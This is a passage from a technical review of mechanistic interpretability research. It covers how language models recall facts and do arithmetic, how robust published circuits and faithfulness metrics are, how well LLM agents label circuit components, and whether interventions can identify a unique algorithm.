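Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, asked how the information travels. They studied the same size of GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions over several layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers. From this and further experiments they derived three steps:

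1. Early MLP layers add many associations to the vector at the subject's last token.
2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position.
3. Attention heads at the last position extract the right attribute from the subject's vector.

For step 1, they converted the subject's vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. The share rose to nearly 50% in the later layers. Zeroing ten early MLP layers at the subject's position reduced it by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. However, the measure counts related words rather than facts. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Bangkok" and "Thailand" as well as "Jakarta".

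For step 3, they checked whether the token that an attention layer promoted most at the last position was the model's eventual answer. It was in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, but for only 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject. The MLP layers promoted the answer in 31.3% of prompts. When an attention layer promoted the answer, the answer ranked on average only about 1,000th in the subject's own vector, so attention does more than copy a finished answer. In GPT-2, 30.2% of these cases involved a head whose weights map the subject to the answer, so some of the stored facts seem to be in the attention heads.

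Geva and colleagues agree with Meng and colleagues that the subject's last token matters, but they think early MLP layers and attention do more to produce the answer. Any explanation based on a single route may be too simple. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to the right answer. For example, some attention heads extract an athlete's sport even when the prompt asks for something else.

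### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues claimed that two to five MLP neurons can hold a relational fact, and called them knowledge neurons. They scored each neuron by

score = w · ∫₀¹ P′(γw) dγ

Here w is the neuron's normal activation, and P′ is the rate at which the probability of the right answer changes with the neuron's activation. If only this neuron varies, the integral equals P(w) − P(0), which is how much zero-ablating the neuron lowers that probability. A high score therefore shows that the neuron affects the probability of the right answer, and calling this "knowledge" claims a good deal more.

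Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar, looking for neurons in BERT behind the choice of "this" or "that" versus "these" or "those". The search found the same neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and another for most nouns paired with "this" or "that". Suppressing the plural neuron also made "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not used those words. It had the same effect on "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but does not require them ("scattered rioting" is correct). The neuron seems to track word co-occurrence more than the grammatical rule.

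Suppressing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's predictions. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that the neurons store patterns of word use, while the rest of the network determines the final output.

They also tested ROME. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that sent people with a toothache to a lawyer, the model still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist. The toothache example is stronger evidence against the idea that ROME edits a fact, because Meng and colleagues had already said that the model stores the two directions of a fact separately. An association stored for Canada therefore need not be stored for Rome as well. The Rome example is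 evidence against calling the stored association knowledge, but only weak evidence against the claim about where it is stored.

### Decoding the lookup neuron by neuron

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a determined attempt to find out how MLP layers look up facts. They studied how Pythia 2.8B performs the narrow task of naming the sport an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

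Google DeepMind's researchers started by simplifying the circuit that recalls an athlete's sport. In this circuit, the first two layers bring the tokens of a name together at its last token, MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the sport, and a few later attention heads carry it to the output. The researchers replaced everything from layer 16 onwards at the name's last token with a linear readout built from the weights of one head, 16.20, and the output matrix. The readout still gave the right sport for 98% of the athletes. They then removed the text before the name and the attention layers from layer 2 onwards. Accuracy was 85% when they read the sport after layer 6, and up to 94% when they included more MLP layers. The model evidently looks up the sport when it processes the name, whether or not the preceding text calls for it.

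That left five MLP layers to explain. Their task can't be linear, because "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" should both give basketball without "Michael Duncan" doing so. The simplest hypothesis was that many neurons each detect a particular combination of names in a single step. Google DeepMind's team tested three of its predictions:

- The layers should work independently. But blocking the paths between them did considerable harm, especially for paths from layer 2.
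- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. But for nine facts about Michael Jordan, the effects of ablating individual neurons were almost uncorrelated from one fact to another, except for two facts whose answers were both years.
- Neurons that affect the answer directly should combine the names themselves. For a neuron's activation N, the team calculated N(Michael Jordan) − N(Michael Smith) − N(Keith Jordan) + N(Keith Smith), which is zero if the two names merely add up and positive if the neuron responds to the combination. Typically only about 23% of this quantity arose in the neuron itself, and the rest came from earlier layers.

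A second hypothesis was that early layers scramble each name into a code unlike that of any other name, and later layers look up the code. If so, probes should not be able to read the sport until the lookup begins. Instead, the probes improved fairly steadily from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. A weaker version, in which the early layers do some scrambling and some lookup, remained possible, mainly because it is very hard to refute.

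One neuron in layer 5 looked meaningful. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time, and mean-ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But on Wikipedia text it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping". "Baseball neuron" is therefore a fair label for what it does in this task, but probably not for what it does in the model as a whole.

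After six or seven person-months, the researchers essentially gave up on interpreting the lookup. They argue that little about a name predicts its owner's sport, so a network has to memorise the pairs, and nothing in training favours doing this in an orderly way. Small networks they trained to memorise random labels were no easier to interpret. They do not claim to have proved that the lookup is uninterpretable, and they point out that 1,500 facts are few for layers with about 10,000 neurons each. They recommend treating these layers as a black box and studying the representations they produce.

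In Marr's terms, they found what the layers compute and where, but no algorithm beyond "look it up". Stopping there seems reasonable for studying how a model uses a fact, but less satisfactory for changing or deleting one.

Researchers still disagree about where facts are located in language models, partly because they treat several questions as one. A fact may be readable in one place, while interventions have the most effect in another and edits work best in a third. Researchers have compared tracing with editing fairly often, but as of August 2026 they had rarely checked whether either agrees with where a fact is readable. Two wordings of the same fact can also lead researchers to different neurons.

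### A bag of heuristics

Arithmetic should be easier to explain, because the answers follow rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Using patching, they found that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where middle and late MLP layers produce the answer. Llama3-8B kept 96% of its performance when they mean-ablated everything outside this circuit.

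For each operation, they then mapped which pairs of numbers activate the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers. One neuron is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns in a single number, such as whether it is even. Together, neurons can produce an answer such as 158 without any one of them identifying it. If one neuron raises the logits of results from 150 to 180 and another raises those of results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by both, and neurons that respond to other patterns narrow the choice further.

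An automatic test matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one such heuristic, where a match required an overlap of more than 0.6 between the prompts that activate the neuron most and the prompts the heuristic covers. Ablating all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and usually lowered accuracy less on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues also ablated neurons chosen for each prompt from the heuristics that should apply to it. This lowered accuracy far more than ablating random neurons from other heuristics.

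This is good evidence that the neurons have the specific effects their labels predict. But the 96% measures how well the located components perform, not how much of that performance the heuristics explain. The labels also don't explain how the model estimates the result. A neuron can respond to results between 150 and 180 only if that neuron, or something before it, has computed roughly how large the result is.

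### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, offered a more unified account of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They proposed that the models represent a number a by the number itself and by its position on four circles:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Together these form a generalised helix. The circle with T = 10 goes round once every ten numbers, so it gives the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by fitting it to GPT-J's activations and patching in the fitted values instead of the real ones. At the best layer, the real activations raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 and the helix raised it by 7.21. The same number of principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by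 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix did worse than principal components on some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it may not be the whole representation.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" argues that GPT-J adds two numbers, a and b, using a version of the clock algorithm found in small networks trained on modular addition. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices that represent a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

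Of the 20 most important attention heads, the researchers classed 11 as moving a and b, the two numbers being added, five as writing the sum to the output, and four as mixed. To test these labels, they replaced each head's output with only what its label allowed, which kept nearly 80% of the effect of the real outputs. For neurons, they fitted each activation, before the neuron's non-linear step, with a formula with linear and periodic terms in a, b and a + b. Patching the fitted values into the top neurons, while replacing all other neurons' activations with their averages, gave about 75% of the performance that the real values gave.

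The evidence that the models represent numbers as helices is stronger than the evidence for how they add them. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They suspect that the model multiplies sines and cosines, but periodic activations would also fit the pizza algorithm. They accept that the clock algorithm may be only one of several methods the models use. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

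### Attribution graphs

Both accounts of arithmetic describe neurons and heads, which often do several jobs. An alternative is to break activations into sparse autoencoder features first and then look for a circuit among the features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this for verb agreement, as in "The girls that the teacher sees have". They kept an error term for whatever the autoencoder missed, and estimated every feature's effect on the output m from the gradient:

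effect ≈ (gradient of m with respect to the feature) × (patched value − normal value)

This estimate needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the features together, so the search needs no prior hypothesis. About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The comparison favours the features, because each error term counts as one node but can carry a lot of information. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning it explained only about a fifth of the behaviour.

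Researchers use attribution graphs to study how a model computes its answer to a single prompt. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers. They then replace the MLP layers with the transcoder and graph how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the answer. A patching sweep might show that a late MLP layer matters for a sum. An attribution graph can also suggest how the sum is computed, for example that a feature for "ends in 6" and a feature for "ends in 9" together activate one for "the sum ends in 5". However, the graph describes the substitute network, so researchers still have to test it by intervening on the original model.

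In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used an attribution graph to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum, and another computes its last digit, 5. If the first path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

The graph is only as informative as its labels, and each label is a separate claim. Suppose a feature is active for 36 + 59 and 16 + 49. It might detect the digits 6 and 9, a sum that ends in 5, or a carry, since both additions have all three. The feature should be active on 31 + 54, which ends in 5 without a carry, only if it detects sums that end in 5. It should be active on 38 + 54, which has a carry but ends in 2, only if it detects carries. Marks and colleagues label features by what activates them or by what they make the model predict. These can differ, so a label that covers both needs evidence for both.

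Features can also have other uses, as the baseball neuron did, which a label based on sums would miss. Another way to check labels is to use them in a practical task. Marks and colleagues improved a classifier that used gender to predict people's professions by removing the features that a person judged irrelevant to the task, and it then performed better on new data. This result supports the labels as a group, though any single one could still be wrong.

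### Do the accounts of addition conflict?

| Account | Models | Method | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Patching, then matching neurons to number patterns | Circuit keeps 96% of performance; 91% of top neurons fit a heuristic (Llama3-8B) |
| Helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Fitting formulas to activations and patching in the results | Fitted neurons give about 75% of the performance of real ones (GPT-J) |
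| Two paths (Anthropic) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attribution graph | One worked example, so no overall share |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the accounts. Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same behaviour in different terms. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 follows both a last-digit heuristic and a wave with a period of 10. Similarly, Claude's last-digit path could use the helix's circles for 2, 5 and 10, and its rough-size path could use the straight line and the circle for 100. Some heuristics are harder to describe as waves. A neuron that is active only for results from 150 to 180 doesn't follow a simple wave with a period of 100, because that wave would also peak between 50 and 80.

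The two studies disagree about the algorithm, and the choice of models doesn't explain why, since both include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Nikankin and colleagues describe many independent rules whose contributions add up, and consider periodic features only part of the explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an intermediate result, the helix for a + b, which earlier layers build and later layers use. One could test this by changing the helix for the sum at the last position and checking whether the later "heuristic" neurons respond to the new sum or to the original numbers. If they follow the new sum, many of the heuristics would be ways of reading out an answer the model has already computed, and the step that computes it would still need an explanation.

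## Audits and repeat measurements of published circuits

The share of a behaviour that a circuit preserves depends heavily on how researchers measure it, even for the same circuit in the same model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* by rescoring published circuits with different forms of ablation.

### One circuit, many scores

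Miller and colleagues list six choices researchers make when testing a circuit's faithfulness, including whether to ablate a component's whole output or only single connections (edges), what value to substitute, and which token positions to ablate. They compared seven well-known studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The IOI circuit's 87% came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages at particular token positions. Small changes to this procedure moved the score:

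- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised it. With particular token positions, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges, so this version is the closest to their hypothesis.
- Using activations from one three-name sentence instead of an average lowered it.
- Ablating at every token position also lowered it.
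- Averaging over more three-name sentences raised it.

The result also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages (75% and 200%) gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, which also gives the lower figure for their circuit. Results varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

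The sports circuit from Google DeepMind's study of factual recall fell to 0% accuracy when Miller and colleagues replaced averages with activations from another athlete's prompt. Guessing among the three sports would give 33%. The other athlete always played a different sport, so the replacement carried evidence for a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues do not think this refutes the original study, which aimed to locate the lookup, not to find a complete circuit.

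Knowing a model's circuit in advance does not always settle which ablation is correct. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so the circuits of the resulting models are known. One such model calculates what proportion of the tokens so far are "x", and one of its edges carries only the tokens' positions. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge seems necessary. But replacing the activation with one from another input preserves the information, because positions are the same in every input, and the edge then seems unnecessary.

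An earlier study had treated the edge as part of the true circuit and concluded that three automatic search methods were imperfect. Those methods replaced activations with ones from other inputs, or approximated doing so. When Miller and colleagues used the reference circuit that matched this ablation and had all three methods search over edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. In IOI, a circuit found with zero ablation would include whatever makes the model expect a name, while one found by substituting averages over three-name sentences would leave it out, because those averages preserve the expectation.

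### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They studied automatic methods that estimate each edge's effect from gradients, average the estimates over many prompts, and keep the strongest edges. Their tasks were IOI, verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

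Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Even when effects in GPT-2 small were measured exactly, by patching, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. With a common gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index:

overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one

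Researchers drew 100 new samples from the original prompts, with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. The overlap was 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. Sampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the prompts and repeats others, so these samples were less varied than new datasets, which may explain part of their lower overlap.

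Changing the search settings could affect the resulting circuit more than changing the prompts. For Greater-Than in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, two settings produced circuits with 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges, yet disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. A researcher who ran only one of these searches could not have told from the score that the other would produce such a different circuit. Some pairs of IOI circuits in this model overlapped just as little, but every IOI circuit disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they are weaker evidence about how stable good circuits are.

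Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap averages above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Their index counts every edge equally, and they accept that a circuit could have a stable core even if its peripheral edges change. They did not test the manual path patching that produced the IOI circuit. Instability does not prove that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, since some of it may come from small samples or rough estimates.

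An unstable circuit weakens some labels more than others. If name mover 9.6 dropped out of the circuit after resampling, it would still copy names, because its copy score comes mostly from its weights, but it would be unclear whether the model relies on it for this task. The label "S-inhibition head" is more vulnerable because it describes an effect on other heads. If the edges that carry this effect appeared in only half the resampled circuits, the label would need a condition saying when it applies. "Backup name mover" is the most vulnerable of the three, since some heads received that label for barely passing a threshold.

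A component that enters a circuit by chance may also get a convincing label. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note that the texts that most activate a direction often suggest a plausible meaning even when the direction is arbitrary. The IOI circuit is a somewhat reassuring case, because Nainani and colleagues found the same 26 heads on altered prompts. They also found extra paths, so the circuit's heads may be more stable than its edges.

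### Circuits as statistical hypotheses

Whether 87% is a good score also depends on what one compares it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to beat the full model as to lose to it. They allowed a win rate between 40% and 60%.
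- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it, at least 90% of the time.

The tests covered two Tracr circuits and four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. The docstring circuit predicts variable names in the documentation of Python functions. The reported percentages are the circuits' win rates against the full model.

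| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, two-layer model | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring, four-layer model | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |

(The main text of the study passes the docstring circuit on minimality, but an appendix fails it.)

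The equivalence test is harsh because it counts how often the circuit outperforms the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that did very slightly worse than the model on every prompt would fail as badly as one that did nothing. The minimality failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's, with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model. Any claim about what those edges contribute to the task needs separate evidence.

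A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test detects no difference or dependence, but a weak test will often miss one that exists. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one.

The circuits did much better when compared with random parts of the same model. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Knocking out any of the four circuits from trained models also did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. The original studies had clearly located something real, but none of these tests checks whether the functional labels are correct, and neither do Wang and colleagues' three criteria.

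### Ten papers and their assumptions

Moving from a measured effect to a claim about a mechanism requires assumptions. For example, a patch shows that a signal normally travels through a component only if the patch does not also switch on a dormant route, as it did in the network that copied a number. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call such conditions identification assumptions and checked whether ten papers had stated theirs. The papers cover circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, and include the IOI study. One person coded each paper on four points:

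| Point coded | Result in ten papers |
|---|---|
| Causal claim in the abstract | 8 implicit; 2 explicit but without the basis for it |
| Identification assumptions in the main text | 0 with a dedicated section; 6 partial; 4 none |
| Test that could refute an assumption | 0 full; 3 partial; 7 none |
| A score such as faithfulness stands in for the assumptions | 5 yes; 3 partly; 2 no |

The two papers that kept scores and assumptions apart were both critiques of existing methods, one of them by Makelov and colleagues.

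Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts do not show how common the problem is. They extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders and again found no section dedicated to assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not normally include such a section. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as using a score in place of assumptions, depending on how they resolved the coders' disagreements.

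The lack of a dedicated section is weak evidence of carelessness, since the convention comes from econometrics and a paper can state its assumptions elsewhere. The audit is also somewhat unfair to the IOI study. It reports 10 patched heads, although the circuit has 26, and it criticises Wang and colleagues for not stating that the circuit includes every causal route, although they tested completeness and published the sets of heads on which the circuit failed. The proposed remedy still seems sensible: papers should say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy behind it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if they were false.

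Sharkey and colleagues argue more broadly that a description of a component is a hypothesis until someone tests it, and they write that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace". One co-author, Arthur Conmy, worked on the IOI circuit, so this is partly self-criticism. They point out that papers usually leave out rejected descriptions, which makes it hard for readers to judge how much testing the final one survived. As better tests, they suggest using the description to predict activations or unusual failures, to build a replacement part, or to reach a practical goal more effectively than other methods do.

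### Review after publication

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with the rival accounts of group multiplication, which both passed peer review before a third study reconciled them. It proposes a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time, and develop shared guidelines from them. The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If a later experiment undermined the label of head 3.0, for instance, the platform would warn anyone following a claim that relied on it.

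Some important corrections do appear outside papers. For example, a commenter on the published causal scrubbing results pointed out that a constant guess would beat most of the scores. The group multiplication case supports the proposal less well, because resolving it took new experiments and a new account of the networks, both published in an ordinary paper. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform needs active users and has none yet.

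### Agents that label components

Language models can do part of this work. Haklay and colleagues built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six published circuits. For each component, the agent inspected attention patterns, converted activations into token predictions, ran patching experiments on prompts it wrote, and revised its hypotheses. A second model, GPT-5, then matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published ones. By this measure the agent seemed competitive with human experts, but it did no better overall than a single request to Claude that included a fixed set of results.

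Agreement with published labels is a poor way to score an agent, partly because the labels may be wrong. Head 2.6 of Pythia-160M has the published label "previous token head", but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks. The score also doesn't depend on how the agent reached its answer, so a lucky guess counts as much as a careful experiment.

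The agent may also have memorised the answer. When asked about the IOI circuit, Claude listed its heads by number and described their roles without running any experiments. Its output during the analysis never mentioned recognising the task and rarely used the paper's terms. It also contained mistakes, so a model may have memorised the paper even if its answers are imperfect.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent relied on memory or evidence by mixing the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. The agent's score barely changed until the shuffled share exceeded 70%, then fell sharply, so memory alone cannot explain its performance. At lower levels of noise, the agent may have relied on memory or may have interpreted the results correctly despite the noise.

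They propose evaluating the agent's own groups with the weight swaps they used on the IOI classes. This evaluation needs no published labels. The table gives the silhouette scores, which are higher for more coherent groups.

| Task and model | Published groups | Agent's average | Agent's best run | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | −0.24 |
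| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 medium | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.28 |
| Contents of boxes, LLaMA-7B | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The agent's groups beat random ones on every task but usually did worse than the published groups. Its best runs beat the published groups on three tasks, though picking the best of 15 attempts favours the agent. The method could wrongly separate two heads that do the same job but read their inputs along different directions, since swapping their weights would break both. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

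In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided published labels by using 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, which gave them 163 components with known roles. They left out two IOI models because of the risk of memorization. Their agent had to assign each component one of five general roles and describe what it did. The best of four language models chose the right role for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Describing the components was harder, and the best score was 0.59 out of 1.

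In a sample that Khan and colleagues checked by hand, the three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. They were weaker at testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which designed weaker tests. Khan and colleagues also gave the same task to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It intervened on the model in only 15 of 31 cases, and in four others it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. It still identified the overall task as often as the structured agent did, so that score did not reveal the missing experiments.

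Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also described the components of a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. Claude described eight of the ten components correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions of the small transformers, got one right and seven wrong. It often described a component as responsible for the answer because the answer was readable from that component's output.

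## Whether interventions can single out one algorithm, and whether that matters

Better experiments would have corrected many of the agents' mistakes. It is less clear that any set of experiments can narrow the possible explanations of a network to one. Researchers have studied this question by testing every candidate explanation of very small networks and by proving what interventions can rule out.

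### Thousands of explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and colleagues, examines a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could list all its possible circuits.

They began by looking for circuits. They ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

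They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms and searching for neurons that might implement them:

1. (A or B) and not (A and B)
2. (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate results differ. With (0, 0) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, inserting the source's value of "A or B" into the base changes the first algorithm's answer from 0 to 1. In the second algorithm, both intermediate results are 0 for both inputs, so no swap changes the answer. Even so, both algorithms fitted the network. The researchers found 159 ways of matching one or the other to groups of neurons, all with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

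Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced these numbers, possibly because it left fewer spare neurons.

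The circuit counts probably overstate the problem. A circuit passes if it computes XOR by itself, so adding an idle neuron to a good circuit can produce another one that passes. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because both algorithms passed a test that can tell them apart at any given site. XOR is an unusually easy case, with only four distinct inputs apart from noise, but the problem also appeared in a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different, but think that anyone who claims so would have to show why.

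### A map that does the computation

The XOR search matched variables to groups of neurons. Distributed alignment search first transforms the activations with a learned alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes empty if this map can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, at least for swaps that use values produced by real inputs. The assumptions are:

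1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Every input produces a different state in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The second assumption almost always holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold for real language models.

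The network that adds x, y and z shows roughly why the result is true. Two hypotheses are that it computes x + y first and that it computes y + z first. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 7, 5) as the source, swapping x + y should give 11 + 3 = 14, while swapping y + z should give 1 + 12 = 13. An unrestricted map can satisfy either hypothesis. Because each state identifies its input, the map can calculate x + y from the state and put it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map must turn the altered coordinates back into a network state. It can use any spare state from which the later layers output 14, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists.

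A different map does the same for y + z and 13. Both maps do the addition themselves, so the perfect score is not evidence of the order in which the network adds. The method requires a network that already performs the task, because the inverse map returns the original state when nothing is swapped.

### Perfect scores in untrained models

Proving that such a map exists does not show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the IOI task. Their algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the repeated name was introduced first or second, then outputs the other name. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learn the task.

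With flexible non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size. These models cannot do the task, so the result goes further than the theorem. The match probably occurs because each swap brings in material from a different sentence. This changes the state even when the variable stays the same, which makes it possible to steer the output through the map.

A finding about location also disappeared with flexible maps. In a small network trained on the four-item equality task from the first study of distributed alignment search, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. Even non-linear maps did not fit every algorithm. The score for one that merely copies the first item stayed at about 50%, which Sutter and colleagues suspect is because their map was too small.

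### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, as a test of what the model has learned should. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. The linear map's score also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned some of the task itself.

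A better argument for linear maps is that attention heads and MLP layers read the residual stream through weight matrices, so a later component can pick out a linear direction in one step. If extracting a variable takes an eight-layer map, the model would presumably need several layers of its own to use it. This is a reason to try linear maps first, but it doesn't prove that the model encodes every variable linearly, and there is evidence that some are not encoded this way. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Without a reason to expect a linear encoding, researchers face the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity that they never resolved for probes.

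Another remedy is to test the map on new inputs. The non-linear map scored poorly on sentences with names that were absent from the training sentences, though it did well on new sentences with familiar names. The new inputs must therefore differ from the training inputs in whatever the map could have memorised. In the control experiment on Alpaca's price comparisons, the structure found in a model with random weights also stopped working when the prompts changed.

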